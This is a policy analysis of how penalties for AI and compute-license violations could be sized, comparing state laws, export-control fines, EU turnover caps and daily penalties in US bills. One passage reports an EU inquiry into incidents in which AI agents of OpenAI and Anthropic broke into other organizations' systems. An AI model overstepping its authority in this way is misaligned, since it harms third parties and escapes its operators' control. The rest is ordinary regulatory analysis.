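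The AI laws also leave open what counts as one violation. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines sixteen terms, but not "violation". Its duties come in different units. A large developer publishes one framework for the whole company, a report for each new or substantially changed model, a summary of internal risks every three months, and a report on each incident. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year without reports and also skips all four quarterly summaries. The maximum penalty for the eight missing documents is $22 million, which is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other seven. If a "subsequent" violation means only one that follows an earlier court judgment, the maximum is $8 million. If a judge treats the whole year as a single failure to report, it is $1 million. Departures from a framework are even harder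 to count, since one decision to release a model without the promised tests might break five commitments in the document.

A compute license would raise this problem more often, because one operator may have several sites and many customers. Suppose an operator with five data centers and 40 large customers, each using all five, fails to file a quarterly report on training jobs.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Cap at California's rate | Cap at New York's and Illinois's rates |
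|---|---|---|---|
| The missing report | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each site | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
| Each customer | 40 | $40 million | $118 million |
| Each customer at each site | 200 | $200 million | $598 million |

The last two columns assume that every violation after the first counts as a later one in New York and Illinois. The maximum is several hundred times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, even though the operator's conduct is the same. An operator that cannot predict which row a court will choose loses much of the certainty a fixed cap should offer.

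Legislators can avoid this by writing the unit into the law, but each choice favors some operators. Counting by site encourages a company to register several buildings as one campus. Counting by customer falls hardest on cloud companies. An operator that trains only its own models has no outside customers and would face the smallest cap, although it may also be the hardest to catch. The run is the most natural unit for an oversized training job, provided the law specifies whether a run that stops and restarts counts as one or two. A cap of $1 million per run would equal about ten minutes of Operator A's sales.

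### Twice the value of the transaction

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export controls on chips and other sensitive goods. It can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* gives the fixed amount as of January 2025, and the agency adjusts it for inflation every year. The fixed amount is the cap for transactions worth less than about $187,000 and for violations that involve no transaction, such as false statements. The rules apply to exporters, not to compute operators as such.

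Basing the cap on transaction value also removes most of the trouble with counting violations. If a company illegally ships $126 million of equipment in 56 shipments, a cap of $1 million per violation allows a penalty of $56 million. If a court treats the shipments as one contract, the same cap allows $1 million. A cap of twice the transaction value allows $252 million in either case.

That example comes from February 2026, when BIS announced that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, would pay $252,500,300 for 56 violations involving sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The company had sent partly built machines to its Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to China without a license, reasoning that they were no longer American goods. The Commerce Department said the sum was the maximum the law allowed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's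 *U.S. firm, Korean subsidiary to pay $252M penalty for illegal exports* (2026). BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on condition that the company pays and completes two audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, settled in July 2025. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold or lent hardware, software and technology to a Chinese military university on the Entity List, using an alias for the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) values those exports at $45,305,317.41, so the penalty was about 2.1 times their value. It could exceed twice the value because BIS brought charges beyond the 56 sales and loans. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* contains 61 charges, including one for passing some of the same software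 on to a second Chinese company and three for downloads by blacklisted customers. The fixed sum may also have raised the maximum penalty, because the 17 software sales in the order averaged about $154,000, and twice that is less than $374,474.

Cadence also pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a criminal case. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the criminal penalty was a $72 million fine and the forfeiture of $45 million, the value of the exports. With the civil penalty, the total would be about $212 million, but the two agencies suspended parts of their fines, which reduced it to a little over $140 million, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). That is about three times the value of the goods. The last sales were in 2020, so the company had the use of the money for almost five years before it settled.

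| Company | Value of the exports | Civil penalty or settlement | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

The German engineering company Bosch sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*. It cooperated with the government and became the first company to escape prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. At twice the value of the sales, its cap would have been $144 million, four times the $36 million penalty. A discount for cooperation encourages companies to come forward, which raises the chance of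 detection, but a company that expects the discount will also expect to pay far less than the cap.

The head of export enforcement told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters, 2026), two weeks after his agency had collected the maximum from Applied Materials. He also said that violators took advantage of his office's staff shortage. Representative Keith Self's bill would raise the fixed sum to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four (Congressman Keith Self, 2025), which would have allowed a penalty of about $504 million against Applied Materials. Senators Kennedy and Kim have proposed a bill to raise the same penalties, but Legilist's *S 4883* (2026) lists no action since its referral to committee in June.

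A penalty of twice the transaction's value is severe for a single sale. An exporter with a 30 percent profit margin earns $30 on $100 of goods and risks $200. But the Applied Materials case shows how a company can gain more than the profit on the illegal sales. Applied Materials had lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment between 2016 and September 2020, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, and its internal messages showed concern that SMIC would turn to competitors. If the illegal shipments were meant to keep a customer of that size, a penalty based on their value doesn't account for the full gain.

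### A cap based on chips or computing time

Legislators could apply the same method to compute operators by setting the cap at twice the market price of the computing time that an unlawful run used. Suppose Operators A and B each used 100,000 chips for 90 days, and chips of that kind rent for $2 an hour. Each run took 216 million chip-hours, worth $432 million, so each cap would be $864 million. A regulator could still value the time even though neither operator paid rent for its own machines. BIS, for example, valued equipment that Cadence had lent, including its software, at $9.9 million.

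The cap could also be based on the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so a cap of twice their price would be $6 billion. The chips' price is a poor measure of the violation, because the cap would be the same for a one-day run as for a 90-day run. A $6 billion cap would also be more than half of what Operator B has spent on compute.

The two operators would face the caps below. None of the three laws limits the size of a training run, so the state-law figures assume that the run passes 10^26 operations and involves a breach on the state's list, such as failing to follow the developer's own framework.

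| Rule | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, first violation | $1 million | None |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, each later violation | $3 million | None |
| Export-control fixed sum, one violation | $374,474 | $374,474 |
| Twice the rental value of the run | $864 million | $864 million |
| Twice the price of the chips | $6 billion | $6 billion |

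Operator B's sales are below the state laws' $500 million threshold. The cap based on computing time is the same for both companies and is the only one in the table close to the $500 million gain.

How well a cap of twice the rent would work depends on where the operator's gain comes from. A cloud company that rents chips to a forbidden customer gains its margin on the rent, much like an exporter, so the cap is reasonable. This case may become common, because the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The cap is less suited to an operator that trains its own model, because its lead over rivals does not lose value when computing time gets cheaper. If chip rents fell by half, the cap would fall to $432 million, less than the $500 million gain.

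The law would also have to state which hours count. If the license allowed 80 percent of the run and only the excess hours counted, the cap would drop from $864 million to about $173 million. The operator keeps the job logs, so it could lower its cap by falsifying them. A regulator could limit this by presuming that the whole cluster ran for the whole period unless the operator proves otherwise.

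Many violations of a compute license, such as refusing an inspection or filing a false report, use no computing time. These two would fall under the fixed sum of $374,474, while the cap for the run the operator may be hiding is $864 million. The law could close this gap for refused inspections by setting the cap at twice the rental value of the site's full computing capacity from the day the operator turned inspectors away until the day it let them in.

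## Caps set as a share of turnover

A fixed cap gives every company the same maximum fine. European Union law ties most of its large fines to turnover instead, so the maximum grows with the company. Three percent of turnover is $3 million for a company that sells $100 million a year and $1.5 billion for one that sells $50 billion. Legislators don't have to guess how large companies will become or revise the percentage for inflation.

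Percentage caps suit violations whose gain also grows with turnover. If a company gains 1 percent of its annual turnover and the cap is 3 percent, the break-even probability is one in three, whatever the company's size. Operator A fits this pattern, because its $500 million gain is 1 percent of its turnover. Operator B gains five times its turnover, so no cap below 500 percent of turnover could deter it, even if the regulator caught every violation.

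Most of these laws therefore also set a fixed sum and apply whichever is higher. Under a cap of 3 percent or €15 million, B's maximum is €15 million, since 3 percent of its sales is $3 million. If the law applied the lower figure instead, A's maximum would fall from $1.5 billion to €15 million. The EU's AI Act does use the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies in Article 99, one of its two main articles on fines. B would not qualify, because EU law limits that category to companies with fewer than 250 staff and either sales of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million.

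### The European tiers

EU competition law has capped fines at 10 percent of turnover since the 1960s. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), extended the method to companies in every industry that handle personal data. Its lower tier caps fines at 2 percent of turnover or €10 million and covers duties such as securing data and reporting breaches. The upper tier caps them at 4 percent or €20 million and covers the basic principles of data protection, people's rights over their data, and transfers abroad. It also covers defying a regulator's order or refusing it access, so a company cannot lower its cap by obstructing the regulator.

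Article 99 of the AI Act sets three tiers of penalty caps. The highest, 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, applies to banned practices such as social scoring and manipulative techniques (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since December 2, 2026, the ban has also covered AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The cap for violating most other duties, including those on high-risk AI systems, is 3 percent or €15 million. For giving false or misleading information to national authorities, it is 1 percent or €7.5 million.

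Article 101 covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets one cap of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for every kind of breach, including ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, or refusing to let the Commission test a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1 percent or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, which does not match the article's text. The Commission imposes these fines itself, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

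The Digital Markets Act governs "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest online platforms. It allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover, and up to 20 percent if a gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar breach within eight years. It sets no cap as a fixed sum, because it covers only very large companies.

The table shows what each cap would be for Operators A and B if the law covered their conduct.

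| Rule | Cap | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, lower tier | 2% or €10 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| GDPR, upper tier | 4% or €20 million | $2 billion | $20 million |
| AI Act Article 99, false information | 1% or €7.5 million | $500 million | $7.5 million |
| AI Act Article 99, most duties | 3% or €15 million | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| AI Act Article 99, banned practices | 7% or €35 million | $3.5 billion | $35 million |
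| AI Act Article 101, model providers | 3% or €15 million | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Digital Markets Act | 10% | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Digital Markets Act, repeat breach | 20% | $10 billion | $20 million |

For A, the break-even probability is 33 percent under Article 101 and 10 percent under the ordinary cap of the Digital Markets Act. For B, it is over 3,000 percent under Article 101, and even the highest cap in the table is only 7 percent of B's gain. In tiers that also have a fixed sum, the percentage cap exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, or €750 million in the 1 percent tier.

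### Whom Article 101 binds

Article 101 applies to anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. It does not apply to a company merely for running the data center where a model is trained. Amazon is covered as the provider of its own models. But if Anthropic broke the rules with a model trained on Amazon's chips, the Commission could fine Anthropic but could not fine Amazon for hosting the run.

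The AI Act does not limit the size of a training run either. Its closest equivalent to a license condition is a duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. If Operator A meant to sell its model in Europe and did not report such a run, the Commission could treat that as a breach. A cloud company that only rented out the chips would have no duty to notify.

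### The first steps since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's official answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes technical talks with companies as its preferred first step. The Commission can impose fines if talks are not enough, and it can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For a company that earns most of its revenue from one model, a recall could cost far more than 3 percent of turnover.

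In late August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the Office very cooperative until then. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

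In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organizations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The same exemption could protect a hidden training run whose model never leaves the laboratory.

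On November 6 the Office sent both companies more specific questions. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which happened in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies changed afterwards, according to the Portuguese newspaper DN (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, admitted in an interview that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations are also possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Her wording suggests that the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings against either company, although Euronews used the word "investigating".

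The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 101 by early December 2026. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, suggests a fine could take years. That law allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover, and the Commission has supervised platforms under it since April 2023. It has preliminarily found a breach in 20 cases and has fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

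The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small office depends heavily on tips, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

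### From the cap to the fine

A cap sets only the maximum fine. The GDPR has the best-documented method for choosing the actual amount. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set it out in five steps in its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023).

1. The authority decides what conduct it is punishing. If linked operations break several provisions, the total may not exceed the maximum for the gravest one. Separate conduct can lead to separate fines, which together may exceed 4 percent of turnover, as Elvinger Hoss' *Calculation of fines under the GDPR* points out.
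2. It picks a starting amount from the tier, the seriousness of the breach and the company's turnover. A breach of low seriousness starts at 0 to 10 percent of the cap, a medium one at 10 to 20 percent, and a serious one at 20 to 100 percent. Authorities may then reduce this amount for companies with turnover below €500 million.
3. It raises or lowers the amount for the company's behavior, such as earlier breaches, cooperation, and whether the company reported itself. The money the company made from the breach also counts.
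4. It checks the amount against the cap.
5. It asks whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjusts it without going above the cap.

The guidelines call the calculation "no mere mathematical exercise". There is no minimum fine, and an authority need not publish its starting amount. A company can look up its cap but can only guess the fine, so it has to estimate its expected penalty largely from the fines regulators have imposed on others.

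The largest example from that time is the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's data protection authority imposed on Meta's Irish subsidiary in May 2023 for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States without adequate protection. Ireland had not planned to impose a fine, but other national authorities objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute by ordering one. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines two days after Ireland announced the decision, but it had published a draft a year earlier, and its reasoning in the Meta case follows the same steps.

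The transfers were a single continuing course of conduct, so one cap applied. Fines for unlawful transfers are capped at 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Meta's turnover in 2022 was $116.6 billion (about €111 billion), so the cap was about €4.4 billion. The EDPB considered the breach very serious because the transfers were systematic and continuous, and it told the Irish regulator to set the fine's starting point between 20 and 100 percent of the cap, or €0.9 billion to €4.4 billion. After weighing the other factors, the regulator fined Meta about €1.2 billion, which was 27 percent of the cap and 1.1 percent of Meta's turnover, or about four days of sales.

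If the Commission treated Operator A as Ireland treated Meta, it would impose 27 percent of a $1.5 billion cap, or about $406 million. That is less than A's gain of $500 million, so the break-even probability rises from 33 percent to 123 percent. A cap that looks sufficient may not deter anyone if regulators normally impose only a quarter of it. If fines stayed at 27 percent of the cap and the detection probability were 25 percent, the cap would have to be close to 15 percent of turnover to deter A.

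Operator B would benefit even more from the method. For companies with sales of €50 million to €100 million, the guidelines let authorities cut the starting amount to between 8 and 20 percent of its normal level. B would be in this group despite having bought $10 billion of equipment. If the Commission did the same under Article 101, the starting amount for a serious breach would fall from between €3 million and €15 million to between €240,000 and €3 million.

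Courts have also resisted giving turnover too much weight. In 2019, Germany's authorities published a model that based fines mainly on worldwide turnover. In 2020, a court in Bonn cut a fine on the telecom company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000. Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022) describes how fiercely the court criticized the emphasis on turnover.

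### Whose turnover, and which year's

A company could try to shrink its cap by putting the risky activity into a subsidiary with few sales. The GDPR prevents this by applying the percentage to the sales of the whole "undertaking", a term it borrows from competition law, as Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* explains. An undertaking is an economic unit that may consist of several companies. For instance, the fine on Meta's Irish subsidiary was based on the sales of the whole group.

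In December 2023, the Court of Justice confirmed that the cap depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. The case concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German landlord that Berlin's data protection authority had fined about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. The main dispute was whether the authority had to identify a guilty manager, and the Court held that it did not, as long as the company had acted intentionally or negligently.

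The ILVA judgment of February 2025 shows how much the cap can depend on whose turnover is counted. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers. Its annual sales were about 1.8 billion kroner, and those of the group that owned it were about 6.6 billion. Four percent of ILVA's own sales was less than €10 million, so the cap would have been the fixed €20 million. Four percent of the group's sales was about €35 million. A Danish court had looked only at ILVA's turnover. The Court of Justice held that the cap is based on the group's turnover, and that authorities should also consider the group's economic strength when setting the actual fine.

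If Operator A puts its data center into a separate company with no sales yet and owns all the shares, competition law presumes that A controls that company, so the cap under the GDPR's upper tier would be $2 billion rather than €20 million. The presumption is much harder to use when investors own the site. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced such an arrangement for a Louisiana data center in October 2025, with Blue Owl's funds owning 80 percent and Meta owning 20 percent and renting the site. To count Meta's turnover toward the cap for the company that owns the building, a regulator would have to prove that Meta decides how that company behaves.

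Financial owners are not automatically exempt from liability. In 2021 the Court of Justice upheld Goldman Sachs' liability for a cable maker's part in a cartel because one of Goldman's funds had controlled the votes in the company. Legislators can avoid most disputes over owners' liability by placing the duty on whoever runs the machines. In the Louisiana example, the duty would fall on Meta, and Meta's own turnover would set the cap.

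Raising the cap does not ensure that the fined company can pay. Under Deutsche Wohnen, the authority uses the undertaking rule to set the size of the fine but still fines the company that broke the rule. If that company owns only mortgaged chips, the authority may collect very little of a $2 billion fine. In competition cases the Commission can also hold the parent company liable, and a compute law would need to provide for the same.

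Article 101 is less clear about whose turnover counts. Article 99 refers to undertakings, but Article 101 never uses that word and refers instead to providers and "their" worldwide turnover. Christoph assumes that the whole group's turnover counts and puts 3 percent of Alphabet's at more than €9 billion. A subsidiary facing a fine would probably argue for a narrower reading.

European caps use turnover from the preceding financial year, which under the GDPR means the year before the authority's decision, not the year before the breach. If Article 101 works the same way, a fine on a company growing as fast as Anthropic would depend heavily on when it was decided. A fine decided in December 2026 would be based on 2025 sales and capped at about $138 million, while the cap a month later would be at least $997 million. For a gain of $500 million, the break-even probability would drop from over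 360 percent to about 50 percent.

Delay lowers the cap for a company whose sales are falling, which gives it a reason to drag out the case. A law could remove this incentive by basing the cap on the company's highest yearly turnover between the start of the violation and the decision.

### Companies with little turnover and heavy spending

The undertaking rule does not raise the cap for Operator B, which has no rich parent company. B's sales are low because its site is new, and it may be most tempted to overtake rivals at this stage. Article 101's fixed €15 million is 0.15 percent of what B has spent on compute.

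Legislators could instead set the cap as a percentage of compute spending. This is similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of using yearly spending to decide which companies the rules cover. The table compares the two bases using the companies' 2026 forecasts, where published, and B's total spending to date.

| Company | 3% of turnover | 3% of capital or compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | over €9 billion | about $6 billion |
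| CoreWeave | about $0.4 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| Operator B | $3 million | $300 million |

Basing the cap on spending instead of turnover nearly triples it for CoreWeave and multiplies it by a hundred for B, but lowers it for Alphabet. A law would therefore do best to use whichever base gives the higher cap. The rate matters too, because B's cap of $300 million is still less than its gain. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the fine has to exceed $2 billion, or 20 percent of what B has spent, to deter B.

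Spending is harder to define than sales. A company that buys chips records a large capital cost in one year, while a company that rents the same chips records smaller payments over several. One year's capital spending falls sharply once construction ends, so the total value of the chips a company owns or leases is a better base. A regulator can also check those chips against supplier invoices and the power a site draws. Long-term purchase commitments would be a poor base. Three percent of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments would be nearly $27 billion, more than half of what the company is likely to sell in 2026, and much of that computing power does not exist yet.

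A cap could also be based on valuation, which is what investors think a company is worth. The Digital Markets Act already presumes that a platform company is large enough to be a gatekeeper if it has either €7.5 billion in yearly EU sales or a market value of €75 billion. Valuation is closer to the gain than sales are, because investors pay for the lead that a new model may bring. Three percent of CoreWeave's market value in November 2026 was about $950 million.

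A cap based on a company's stock market value would fall with its stock price, which can halve within months and may drop on the news of an investigation. Private companies are valued only when they raise money, at a price they negotiate with investors. Stock market value works better for deciding which companies a law should cover than for deciding how much one of them should owe.

Setting the cap as a multiple of the gain avoids having to choose between sales and spending as its basis. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which covers insider trading, requires countries to set the maximum fine at no less than three times the profit made or loss avoided, where authorities can determine it. A cap of three times the gain would be $1.5 billion for both operators, with a break-even probability of 33 percent. As with any rule based on the gain, the regulator would have to prove how large the gain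 was. GDPR authorities can already consider the gain when they choose a fine, but they cannot exceed the cap, even when the gain is larger.

The simplest repair is to raise the fixed sum. The sum in Article 101 has to be low because small start-ups can also provide general-purpose models. A compute license would apply only to companies with billions of dollars of equipment, so a fixed sum of $2 billion would not threaten small businesses. It would also give B the same 25 percent break-even probability that A has under the GDPR's upper tier. But a higher cap would not increase what the regulator could recover from B.

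## Penalties that accrue each day

A cap based on turnover rises with the size of the company but not with the length of the breach. Under a 3 percent cap, Operator A can owe up to $1.5 billion whether an unlawful run lasts one day or one year. With a daily penalty, the total owed grows each day the breach continues.

Legislators use daily penalties for two purposes. The first is to punish a continuing violation, in which case the regulator charges for every day the breach lasted, including the days before anyone noticed it. The second is to end a breach that is still going on. The regulator orders the company to do something by a certain date and charges for each later day on which the company has not done it. EU law calls this a periodic penalty payment. A company that breaks a rule for 90 days and then stops may owe 90 days of penalties for the continuing violation, but it owes no periodic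 penalty payment if it received no order before it stopped.

### Charging for the days of a breach

All penalties in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, accrue daily. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

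The lowest rate is a flat $10,000 a day, which a large developer would owe for working on a frontier model without a current registration, giving false information in the registration, or paying the registration fee late. Operator A earns that much in about six seconds. For most other duties, such as following a published safety framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The maximum for disobeying an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce is $10 million for each day.

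The registration rule is in the same section of the bill as the duties that carry the $1 million maximum, and that maximum applies to anyone who "violates this section". A government lawyer could therefore ask for $1 million a day from an unregistered developer. The developer would reply that Congress wrote a specific penalty for this breach, and that courts usually apply a specific clause over a general one. The two penalties differ by a factor of 100, so the bill should state which one applies.

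The daily clause accounts for most of the bill's added strictness. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes a penalty of $1 million per violation in the earlier June draft and mentions no daily count. Under that wording, a developer that went 90 days without publishing its framework would owe at most $1 million instead of $90 million.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would require a developer that breaks its rules to pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum. A minimum stops a sympathetic judge from reducing the penalty to almost nothing, but a company that missed a deadline by a week because of a clerical error would owe at least $7 million.

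The table applies these rates and those of the AI Kill Switch Act to Operator A's 90-day run. It assumes that the law covers the conduct, that each day counts as one violation, and that any emergency order is in force for all 90 days.

| Rule | Daily amount | 90 days | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 | $900,000 | over 55,000% |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | up to $1 million | $90 million | 556% |
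| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | at least $1 million | at least $90 million | 556% or less |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | up to $2 million | $180 million | 278% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | up to $10 million | $900 million | 56% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | up to $20 million | $1.8 billion | 28% |

Operator A gains about $5.6 million a day from the run. A longer run raises the gain and the penalty together, so the break-even probability does not change and deterrence depends on the daily rate. If the detection probability is 25 percent, the rate has to exceed $22 million a day to deter Operator A, and no rate in the table is that high. The two emergency rates are still likely to work, because a regulator that has ordered a company to stop will be watching it, and the detection probability is then close to 100 percent. A rate of $1 million a day cannot deter Operator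 A even if the regulator catches it every time, unless the run breaks six or more rules at once and the court counts each one separately.

The FRONTIER Act would also cover Operator B if B trains its own models. The bill defines a large developer as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and B meets both tests. B would face the same $90 million as A because the daily penalties don't depend on revenue. But the bill's strictest duties, which include giving a licensed outside organization access to records and staff, apply only to companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and B's revenue is too low.

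### Which days count

The days of a violation are easy to count when a developer fails to do something required. If a developer has to publish a framework and does not, the violation runs from the due date to the day of publication. The days are harder to count when the violation is a false statement. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making false statements in the report that accompanies a new model. If a developer publishes a false report and leaves it online for a year, the penalty is $1 million if the violation is the act of publishing, or $365 million if each day online counts. Legislators could settle this by requiring developers to correct false reports and counting the days until they do.

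For a training run, the natural count is the number of days the chips were working. That count stops when the run ends, even though the company then begins to profit from the finished model. If the law also forbids keeping or using a model from an unlawful run, penalties keep accruing until the company deletes it. Operator A would then owe far more than 90 days of penalties for a model it used for two years, so its penalty would grow while it profited from the model.

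Daily penalties can also accumulate while a company hides a violation. Suppose a law requires a report on every large run and charges $1 million for each day the report is overdue. Operator A never files, and the regulator finds out two years later. By then the cap is $730 million, and the break-even probability has dropped from 556 to 68 percent. Such a rule partly makes up for a low chance of detection, because the violations that take longest to find carry the largest penalties. It also gives a company that regrets not reporting a reason to file sooner.

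The time limit for lawsuits eventually stops this growth. A general federal statute gives the US government five years to sue for a civil penalty unless another law sets a different limit. In Gabelli v. SEC (2013), the Supreme Court held that the five years start when the violation occurs, not when it is discovered, even in fraud cases. If each day is a new violation, the government can still sue over the most recent five years, which at $1 million a day comes to about $1.8 billion. But if the false report was one violation on one day, the government can no longer sue after five years, even if the company concealed the violation the whole time.

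### The bills of December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger bills appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that can block dangerous models. The comparison covers powers and duties but gives no penalty amounts. The July rates therefore show only what the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors considered adequate, and the revision may have changed them.

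The revision changes what a developer could owe in total. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The revised bill would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. A developer that failed to report an incident might then owe both a daily federal penalty and a state penalty for the same failure. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

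Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that released one without approval would be in violation until it withdrew the model. It could do so within hours if the model ran only on its own servers, but not if it had published the weights and others had copied them. Under a simple daily clause, the penalty for publishing weights would therefore grow for as long as the model existed. A drafter could avoid this by charging a large fixed sum for publishing the weights and a daily sum for continuing to offer the model as a service.

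The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a limit on training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's models improve or the "inputs" to developing them, which include computing power. If the limit applied to computing used in a quarter, Operator A would cross it on a particular day, and each further day of training would be a violation. If the limit applied to how fast models improve, the first day of violation would be unclear, because models are tested at intervals and one may pass the limit weeks before anyone measures it.

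Hashim and colleagues write that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once. During those 18 months, the penalty for defying an order would matter far more than any penalty for an ordinary breach.

### Periodic penalty payments under Article 75c

The EU AI Act's *Article 75c*, added in July 2026, allows the AI Office to charge a company for each day it fails to comply. It covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises, which are broadly those built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms. The article applies to "operators", which the Act defines as providers, manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and representatives, so it does not cover a company that only runs a data center. Operator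 A would have to sell a chatbot or a similar product in Europe to be covered.

The Office can use the payments to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal request for information, give complete answers to inspectors, take corrective action, keep a binding promise, or comply with a decision finding that it broke the law. Each day's payment may not exceed 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover, and the payments run from a date set in the Office's decision. Operator A's average daily turnover is $137 million, so its limit is $6.85 million a day.

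The article limits each day's payment to 5 percent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous year. Read literally, this might allow a daily payment of 5 percent of a whole year's turnover, which is $2.5 billion for Operator A. A court would almost certainly apply "average daily" to both terms, as EU competition law does, and the article also requires the payments to be proportionate.

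Suppose that on day 30 of Operator A's 90-day run, the Office orders it to admit inspectors, with daily payments starting on day 40 if it refuses. If A keeps the inspectors out until the run ends, it owes up to $342 million for those 50 days. If it keeps refusing, the total could pass its $500 million gain on day 113. If the Office learns of the run only on day 91, A owes no periodic penalty payments, because they do not cover days before the decision. The Office could still impose an ordinary fine for any breach it could prove.

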